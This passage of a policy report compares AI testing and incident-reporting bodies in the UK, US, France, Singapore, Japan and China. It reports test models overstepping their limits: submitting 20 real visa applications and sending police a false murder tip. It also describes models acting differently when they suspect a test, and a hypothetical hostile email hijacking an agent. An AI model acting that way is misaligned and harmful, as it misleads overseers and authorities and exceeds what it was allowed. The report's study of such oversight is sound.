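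Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, when the person searched for was not in the database, the software wrongly suggested somebody in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. The last figure combines 0.4% for black men with 9.9% for black women. An evaluator who had broken the results down only by race would have missed the difference between black men and black women.

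These rates are for a low threshold, the minimum similarity score at which the software counts two faces as a possible match. The user chooses the threshold, and lowering it produces more correct matches and more false ones. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. NPL could measure how the threshold affected each group, but others chose the threshold.

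Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before it commented publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the office had not been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without statistically significant bias since receiving NPL's findings. NPL's test therefore contributed to the purchase of a replacement, which is better evidence of influence than most testing bodies can offer. But for a time, the regulator with the legal powers to act did not have the laboratory's results.

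The government is now paying NPL to do more of this work. A contract notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site, values the new Centre for AI Measurement at £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year, from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives the opening date as 10 November 2026. The centre will study how to define and measure AI performance, help companies try new ways of checking their systems, and coordinate the people who do such checks.

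BSI writes formal standards and also sells certification. In January 2026, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which judges whether certifiers are competent, accredited BSI to certify AI, according to the testing-industry association BMTA. BSI and NPL also run the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. Computer Weekly described the hub at its launch in *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022).

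### What UK AISI's access depends on

UK AISI has far more money than NPL's new centre and much better access to advanced models, but it has no legal right to that access and lost some of it twice in September 2026.

In the first case, Anthropic itself declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use the model. The public could use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. UK AISI would therefore have learned less about what the underlying model could do by testing Fable after its release, and it would have been too late to change the safeguards before launch.

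It is unclear why Anthropic refused. Ticong points out that the previous version, Mythos 5, was also restricted to American organisations, yet UK AISI had tested it. Mythos 5 was behind most of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July incident, which might have made Anthropic warier, but neither side has said so publicly.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Access returned after 17 days, according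 to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The day after the Telegraph's story, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

A request alone was enough to block access. A testing institute without legal powers therefore needs the goodwill of the companies and, if they are foreign, of their governments too. Britain could pass a law requiring access, but it might then have to demand a model that the US government had asked the company to withhold. The European Commission already has such a power and could face the same conflict.

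Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should rely less on early access to unreleased models. They suggest building on Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. They also want the institute to help set requirements for private evaluators, which the accreditation service could then certify. This work would continue even if the US government's attitude changed, but it would not give the British government information about what an unreleased model can do, which was the reason for creating the institute.

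### France's laboratory and the European test facilities

Unlike NIST, LNE certifies companies: since 2021 it has offered a voluntary certificate for the processes they use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. The certificate does not cover the products themselves. If the vendor of an email agent held one, that would suggest the vendor tests updates before releasing them, but it would not show how often a hostile message hijacks the agent.

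LNE tests products at facilities called LEIA, where it can examine software in simulation or put a physical robot in front of a simulated environment. It also runs comparative trials. In the ROSE challenge, which began in 2018, LNE and agricultural researchers assessed weeding robots from four teams on plots sown with maize, beans and selected weeds. They scored plant recognition and weed removal separately, because a robot's makers need to know whether it left a weed standing because it failed to detect it or failed to hit it.

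Field trials like these are expensive for a small company. In January 2023 the European Commission and national governments launched four testing and experimentation facilities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. The facilities, each a network of sites in several countries, cover manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. A company with a nearly finished product can use their equipment and specialists, often at a reduced price. LNE contributes test methods and evaluations to the farming and health networks, among others. The facilities cannot approve a product for sale, but a company may use their results as evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

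France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) began in January 2025 as a partnership between existing bodies: LNE, Inria (a computer science institute), ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency) and PEReN (a government unit that analyses digital platforms). France has no large new institute like UK AISI for the most advanced models. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer INESIA. This gives security officials a formal role in French AI testing, as they have in the American process for covered frontier models. However, LNE is a member of the French partnership, while the American agencies only have to consult NIST.

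INESIA has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or staff. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises them to first establish what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

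### Tools and guides in Singapore and Japan

Singapore has put much of its effort into tools that companies can run themselves. IMDA, the agency behind the 2024 multicultural red-teaming exercise, introduced AI Verify in 2022. The toolkit combines software tests for properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of the company's procedures. It produces a report but sets no pass mark. A second tool, Moonshot, tests language models. NAAIMES recommends it, along with Inspect, for avoiding errors in home-made test software.

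In 2025 IMDA and the foundation that maintains AI Verify piloted tests of finished products by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found that ready-made test data seldom fitted their product, so they had to create their own. They also found that testing only the final output could miss faults in earlier steps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has since published advice on testing whole systems rather than models alone.

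Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. It has published guides to red-teaming and to choosing what to evaluate. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate serious problems and advise companies, but it sets no fines of its own. A Japanese developer that ignores the institute's guides is therefore in much the same position as an American one that ignores NIST's. Japan's most visible testing has been in international exercises, where it has helped lead work on how models behave in languages other than English.

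### Testing agents in nine languages

These exercises are part of the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government. The American and British institutes had also dropped the word "safety" from their names.

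The network has run three joint tests. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third test, which had two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated software tools in nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote new tasks. Japan, Australia and South Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English data. Participating countries translated the material and had people review the results in their own languages.

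Two anonymous models, acting as agents, behaved safely in about 40% of cases in English. This was slightly better than the overall result for other languages, though English did worse in some categories. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, the best results had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

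The researchers also checked whether two language models could do the grading. One model disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. As with attack success rates, grading errors can distort the main result. If people judge 40 of 100 runs safe, a model that wrongly passes 18 of the other 60 and fails 5 of the safe ones would rate 53 safe.

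An agent calls its tools by name, so the testers had to decide whether to translate names such as "send_email" as well as the user's request. Tests of conversation don't have this problem. Translating everything may break the tools, but translating too little makes the test unlike an office that works in Korean.

UK AISI led the other part, on hacking skills. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Japan, along with Britain and Singapore, as a leader of the whole exercise. Evaluators in Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same public benchmarks and varied the settings. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the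 tasks that the agents failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the scores too low.

The AI Office is an unusual participant because it is a regulator. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists it as one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. It was therefore learning to run such tests alongside institutes that have no enforcement powers. The models were open, so no company had to decide whether to show a regulator anything private.

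### The guidance of July 2026

The network's first guidance document, completed for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers automated tests of language models. Much of its advice follows NIST AI 800-2, but it adds a warning that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and evaluators should report this when it happens, though a model may also notice without mentioning it.

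NAAIMES left out a great deal:

- red-teaming and tests of safeguards
- agents, for which it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other work
- propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can
- uplift studies and tests of expert skills
- how to build a new evaluation, and how to interpret the results of any evaluation.

The document covers neither agents nor attacks, so it would not help a firm find out whether strangers could hijack its email agent. Starting with automated capability tests made sense because the members already had the most in common there, and they plan to work on agents next. The document also doesn't cover how to judge from a score whether a model is dangerous. That omission may matter most for comparisons between countries, because two institutes could follow the document exactly, get the same score and still disagree about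 the danger.

### A joint British and American test

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. This gave defenders a few days' notice of the model's hacking skills before the planned download date.

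The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks on browser flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark six days earlier, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

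The second test simulated a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Its one success does prove that it can complete the attack, at least on a network without defenders, where setting off an alarm has no consequences.

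Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare ability rather than ease of misuse. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

Both institutes belong to governments that see China as a rival. A joint assessment of an American model, published in the same detail, would be better evidence that the partnership is even-handed, but the institutes last published one in 2024.

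### China and the question of openness

China's arrangement differs most from NIST's. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates public chatbots and similar services, and providers must file many of these services with the CAC before launch. TC260, a national standards committee that the CAC helps oversee, writes the security standard that providers use for their assessments. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but a provider that ignored it would have trouble getting through the filing.

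TC260 also set pass marks, which NIST and ISO leave to others. Under the rules it published in 2024, which became the basis for the national standard, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The last rule stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would still pass a 1,000-question test by chance about one time in six.

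The standards committee can set pass marks that providers have to meet because an enforcer backs it, but those pass marks include a political test. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". A single score covers both the technical and political tests, so a provider can't separate them.

State technical bodies do other testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. In 2025 the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, which works under the CAC, organised a public search for flaws in 15 AI products from Chinese companies. It announced that participants had found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to language models. The search resembled the Arlington exercise that NIST ran in 2024, but a regulator's technical arm organised the Chinese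 one and announced the total within months.

There is very little evidence that companies hide more from testers who work for a regulator. Chinese providers are required to take part in the filing, so their participation doesn't show how candid they are. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, but not what the companies reported during it. American testing agreements are just as private. Moonshot and Z.ai release their models for anyone to download, but that doesn't show candour either, since a company can publish a model without disclosing its security breaches.

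Singapore is a small counterexample. IMDA regulates telecommunications and media, and it includes the country's data protection commission, which can fine companies. Companies still joined its AI testing pilot, perhaps because the testing was voluntary and set no pass mark. Those that expected bad results may also have stayed away.

Comparing countries can't settle whether a testing body's power to punish developers affects what they share with it, because the countries' companies, laws and politics also differ. A better test would compare what one developer shares about the same model with UK AISI, which cannot punish it, and with the EU's AI Office, which can. Both now deal with the leading American developers, but neither publishes what it receives.

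## Why a company might tell a standards body what it would not tell a regulator

In theory, companies should be more candid with a body that cannot fine them. American aviation, railways and construction offer some evidence on whether they are.

### The argument as an inequality

Suppose a stranger's email hijacks an accounting firm's AI email agent and makes it forward the payroll file. The agent's vendor works out how the attack got through. Other vendors could use the details to protect their own agents, and testers could add the attack to their exercises. But disclosing the details would mostly benefit others, including the vendor's competitors, while the vendor would risk a fine, lawsuits, the loss of trade secrets and a damaged reputation.

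A company that considers only its own interests will share the details if:

Expected benefit > expected penalties + expected lawsuits + expected loss of secrets + expected damage to reputation

Each term on the right is the extra loss that sharing adds. If the accounting firm is going to sue anyway, for example, the vendor should count only the help its report would give the firm's lawyers. The benefit on the left includes technical help, warnings from other companies, and a smaller risk that someone later exposes the incident and accuses the vendor of hiding it.

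With invented figures, the vendor's calculation might look like this:

| | Telling a regulator | Telling a standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the vendor | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Penalties: chance of a $2 million fine rises by 10 percentage points | $200,000 | $0 |
| Lawsuits: chance of losing $1 million rises by 5 points | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Secrets: chance of losing $1 million rises by 2 points | $20,000 | $20,000 |
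| Reputation: chance of losing $600,000 in sales rises by 5 points | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Decision | Stay silent | Share |

If the details would save 40 other vendors $50,000 each, the vendor's silence costs them $2 million. That doesn't enter into its decision.

The result depends on the standards body keeping the report confidential. If there is more than a 25% chance that a regulator will obtain it, the expected penalty exceeds $50,000 and the vendor is better off saying nothing. Lawsuits can also deter sharing, even though the standards body itself could never punish the vendor. If sharing raised the chance of losing the $1 million case by 15 percentage points instead of 5, the total cost would be $200,000 and the vendor would stay silent.

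A regulator can also encourage reporting by penalizing companies that hide incidents. If the vendor faced a 20% chance of a $1 million fine for hiding the incident, reporting would save it an expected $200,000. That would raise the benefit of telling the regulator to $350,000, more than the $300,000 cost. The vendor would then report, though perhaps no more than the law required.

### Why pilots report to NASA

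In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no authority over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA staff can phone the person who filed a report to ask questions, and they remove identifying details before passing anything on.

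The pilots also have legal protection. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement actions. The exceptions are accidents and criminal offences, which the programme excludes. The FAA can still act on what it learns in other ways, for instance from an air traffic controller. Even then, under FAA policy, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still put the violation on record. The pilot qualifies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

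A pilot who reports may therefore end up better off than one who stays silent. The vendor in the invented example benefits less from reporting. Telling the standards body adds no penalty, but it gives no protection if a regulator finds out some other way.

NASA's system has received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026; first released in 2025), a study of nine American industries. Wei and Heim credit the legal guarantees, the removal of names and the FAA's early consultation with the industry, as well as the choice of NASA.

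The railways show what happens when some of these conditions are missing. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for close calls, and NASA receives those reports too. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. Railroad workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas any pilot can report to NASA.

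AI looks more like the railways in this respect, because the company usually holds the information and decides whether to share it. Removing names would also be less effective. A report of a misread altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but readers could probably guess which of a handful of developers had reported an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete in ways that may discourage sharing, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

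### NIST's building investigations

NIST has investigated structural failures, including the 2001 collapse of the World Trade Center and the 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida. Congress has barred anyone from using any part of NIST's report on such a failure as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over matters the report covers (15 U.S.C. § 281a).

The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 adds some protection for people who volunteer information to NIST. NIST must keep safety information confidential if it is not directly related to the failure under investigation and the director finds that releasing it would discourage others from coming forward. An engineer who reports a similar weakness in another building might qualify, but the builder of the collapsed building would not get this protection for information about the collapse, which is probably what it would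 most want to keep private.

The ban on using NIST's report in lawsuits is also narrow. Victims' families can still sue and demand the builder's drawings and emails. This seems a fair compromise, since NIST can explain why a building fell without its report being used to decide who pays, and the families keep the evidence they would have had without the report. A similar rule for AI would let NIST publish an analysis of the hijacked email agent without giving the accounting firm's lawyers an expert report to use in court.

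However, these investigations are weak evidence that companies confide in NIST because it can't punish them. The 2002 Act lets investigators enter the site of a building failure and lets NIST issue legally binding subpoenas for documents or testimony. NIST still can't fine a builder or impose a building code. Congress could give it similar powers to investigate AI incidents without making it a regulator, but has not done so.

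### Evidence from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems. Systems run by non-regulatory agencies are mostly non-punitive and meant for learning. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because learning requires candour and companies are less candid when they might be fined.

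A regulator may not want to invite reports that make its past supervision look poor, and Wei and Heim suggest that non-regulators face less of this pressure. The operator of a reporting system can also give companies more reason to take part. Wei and Heim give the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. It lets outside parties help with its investigations, and companies join partly to get the information.

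Fear of lawsuits is one of the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept opposing lawyers from obtaining the reports. People don't always act as they say they would in surveys, but the answers suggest that the doctors wanted protection from lawsuits, which a non-regulatory recipient can't provide by itself.

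The study can't show how much it matters who receives the reports. It covers industries chosen for their well-established reporting systems, and those systems differ in many ways besides who runs them. It says only that non-regulators "could" win more trust. It also leaves out security incidents, in which an outsider attacks an AI system, so the hijacked email agent falls outside its main subject. Reports on security incidents need tighter control than most safety reports because the details can help another attacker.

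### Proposals for an AI incident hub at NIST

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), which proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub and suggested that Congress house it at NIST. The paper compared NIST to NASA because NIST does not enforce the law and already works closely with industry. NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws.

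The hub would accept reports of actual harm, near misses and newly discovered dangers from companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public. The form would have few compulsory questions, and reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports. This is a sensible way to increase the benefit of reporting, since a company that stayed silent would miss warnings its competitors received.

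In a later memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto explains why the hub would need a statute. Legislation could guarantee confidentiality and make companies more confident that the system would last. A promise by NIST's current management would not assure them of either, especially after the changes of leadership and political direction at its AI testing centre.

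Under the 2024 proposal, though, enforcers might learn which companies had reported. Croxton and colleagues say that the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), while taking steps to minimise retribution against companies that had volunteered them. They also argue that reporting would earn companies favour with enforcement agencies. Both points assume that enforcers would know who had reported. In the invented example, a 25% chance of this was enough to cancel the advantage of reporting to a body without enforcement powers. NASA's system avoids the problem by removing names and limiting what the FAA may do with the reports.

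Money is another obstacle. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, at least as much as CAISI's entire budget. Congress considered two bills with similar aims in 2024 but enacted neither. The Secure AI Act would have established a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which passed a House committee that September, would have required a report on setting up such a database.

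### What telling NIST can still cost

NIST is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. When NIST asked for public comments on its TEVV-Athlon draft, it warned that all of them could be released under the Act and asked people to leave out proprietary information. A confidential incident report would have better protection, because the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Another law bars federal laboratories from disclosing confidential commercial information that a company supplies under a cooperative research agreement.

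These exemptions fit some parts of an incident report better than others. The design of the vendor's attack filter is probably a trade secret. The exemption less clearly covers the fact that an engineer ignored a warning in March. If someone challenged NIST's refusal to release that fact, a court would decide. A small vendor without a research agreement would have to rely on the general exemption.

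Candid reports can also be used against a company in court. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a useful report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. The accounting firm's lawyers might not need to ask NIST for the report, because they could ask the vendor for its copy. Companies that expect this may write less down, as Wei and Heim note, and then they can't learn much from the incident.

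Other agencies can also demand information directly from the company. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, according to CBS News. The documents it wanted reportedly included material on safety incidents. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it needed no new AI statute to make these demands. If the email agent's vendor had told customers that their files were safe, the FTC could demand the records of the hijacking whether or not the vendor had already told NIST.

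A company also has trouble judging the boundary between NIST and the enforcers when both answer to the same administration. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a co-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. In October 2026 Anthropic told the force about incidents from its own testing. In one of them, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form could not load it, found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 applications there. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

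The task force responded publicly the same day. Its statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and warned that the force would not tolerate "delayed notification". It named no penalty for companies that fail to report. The government had good reason to object to false visa applications and a two-month delay. But another developer with a similar incident would have seen a company come forward and be publicly rebuked by a group that included the head of an enforcement agency. That developer might report faster, or it might look for a reason to think its own incident too minor to mention.

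### Volunteers choose what to report

Even if reports were perfectly confidential, NIST would get a distorted picture, because companies would choose which incidents to report. Suppose a vendor has 100 incidents and near misses in a year, 20 of which harm a customer. It reports half of the 80 harmless ones and a tenth of the harmful ones. NIST receives 42 reports, of which only two, or about 5%, involve harm. A more open vendor with the same record that reported everything would show the true share, 20%, and look much worse.

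Harmless events are still worth collecting because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, and the company has less to lose by describing it. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A payroll file that the outgoing-mail filter caught is a good subject for a voluntary report. NIST can learn from such reports that a weakness exists, but not how common it is.

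Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that voluntary reporting therefore can't work alone. They propose a combination of three channels:

- Mandatory reporting, in which organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- Voluntary reporting, for incidents that the mandatory rules do not cover.
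- Citizen reporting, through which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report what companies leave out.

They also want all three to use compatible definitions and forms so that analysts can combine the results. They recommend an independent board to investigate the most significant incidents.

Their most striking evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. Part of the gap is probably because the Joint Commission collected only events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York's list was broader.

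Dixon and Frase also report that New York used its data to write new procedures to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and that such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers that small, the drop could easily be chance. The example is better evidence that the state had enough reports to notice a pattern and act on it.

Other evidence suggests that a legal duty to report can change companies' behaviour as well as collect information. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But companies can exploit loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where the rules were unclear, car manufacturers gave confusing answers to federal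 safety investigators who asked for documents about defects, and denied that there were any. One later recalled its cars for a defect it had denied.

A regulator can learn from a mandatory report that something happened, but a company that could be fined has every reason to describe it as narrowly as possible. The hybrid model gives the regulator the basic facts of serious cases and a standards body the details and the near misses. Once the regulator knows about the hijacked email agent, the vendor can no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping the incident from NIST. The vendor might still fear that the technical details would prove negligence, so it would need some assurance about who could use them.

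The main objection is the reporting burden. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies already had at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. Three more channels with three different forms would make that worse. A vendor could instead fill in one set of basic facts for every recipient and send the sensitive analysis separately to NIST. Aviation manages with many channels. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers.

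### The protections that NIST lacks

Companies would confide in NIST only if the law limited what others could do with their reports. The most important rule would bar regulators from using a report to punish the company that sent it. The rule should have exceptions for crimes and serious harm, and regulators should remain free to act on evidence they find elsewhere. Otherwise a company could claim immunity for its worst conduct by reporting it to NIST.

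A second rule should keep the report and NIST's analysis out of damages suits, while leaving the vendor's own logs and emails available to the people it harmed. The law should also exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and stop NIST from sharing a reporter's identity without consent, except where regulators may act. These protections need a statute, because a later administration can cancel an agreement or a policy, and neither can bind a court hearing a customer's lawsuit.

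Existing American laws contain most of these protections, but none combines them for AI incidents reported to NIST:

| What the law protects against | Pilots' reports to NASA | NIST's building investigations | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | AI incident told to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The FAA can't use the report, except for accidents and crimes | No general protection | Regulators can't use shared threat information to punish lawful activity | No specific protection |
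| Lawsuits | No general protection | Nobody can use NIST's report in a damages suit | Nobody can sue over the act of sharing, but victims can sue over the breach | No specific protection |
| Public release | NASA removes identifying details | NIST withholds some voluntary information | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | General exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information |

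The 2015 Act comes closer than any other federal law to covering the hijacked email agent. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the methods attackers use to get past security controls. The text of the hostile email would probably qualify. But to be protected when sharing with the government, companies generally have to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a vendor that sent the email only to NIST might not be protected. The Act is also a poor fit for incidents without an attacker. If the agent had sent the payroll file to the wrong client because two names were similar, the vendor would have no cyber threat to report, and the same problem applies to the visa applications.

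A separate 2002 law protects information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that companies voluntarily give to Homeland Security. It limits both the public release of that information and its direct use in civil suits. The law might help a power company whose AI agent had caused a near miss, but probably not the accounting firm's vendor.

Companies can't count on the 2015 Act for long, either. It has lapsed repeatedly and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration has also called for a renewal of several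 years. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He gives up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

The administration is also trying to reduce the risk of reporting without waiting for Congress. A White House memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber incidents they have no duty to disclose. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies are to review their regulations and suggest ways to reduce the legal risk for companies that come forward. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported. If the FTC promised not to use voluntary reports in enforcement, that would remove one of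 the vendor's largest risks in reporting. The accounting firm could still sue, because a memo can't take away a private company's right to go to court.

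## The channels for AI incident information

A company that has decided to report an AI incident still has to work out whether the event counts as one and who to tell.

### What counts as an AI incident

American guidance on computer security incidents assumes an intruder. NIST has published such guidance since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*) and last revised the current guide, SP 800-61, in 2025. The guide uses the definition in federal law, under which an incident jeopardises information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or breaks a law or a security policy. A stranger's email that hijacks an accounting firm's AI agent and makes it forward the payroll file easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a case where nobody attacks and the agent sends the file to the wrong client because two names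 are similar, since the firm had given the agent access to the mailbox and permission to send from it.

When NIST asked for comments on the security of agents, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that neither the statute nor SP 800-61 fits an authorised agent that causes harm, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of more than 80 comments filed in March 2026. The definition could still cover an agent that sends one client's papers to another, if the firm has a written rule against it. But a response team that looks for a stolen password or a malicious program will find neither, and resetting the agent's password won't stop it from confusing the two clients again.

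In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA introduced a separate term, the "control incident". In one of these, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of this. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so the hijacked email agent falls outside the new definition. Applied to a few cases, the two definitions give these results:

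| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the agent forward the payroll file | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| The agent sends the file to the wrong client unprompted | Doubtful, unless it broke a security policy | Probably |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's computers | Yes | Yes, if nobody told it to |
| An agent under test sends the police a false tip through a public form | Doubtful, because anyone may use the form | Probably, if this went beyond the intended task |
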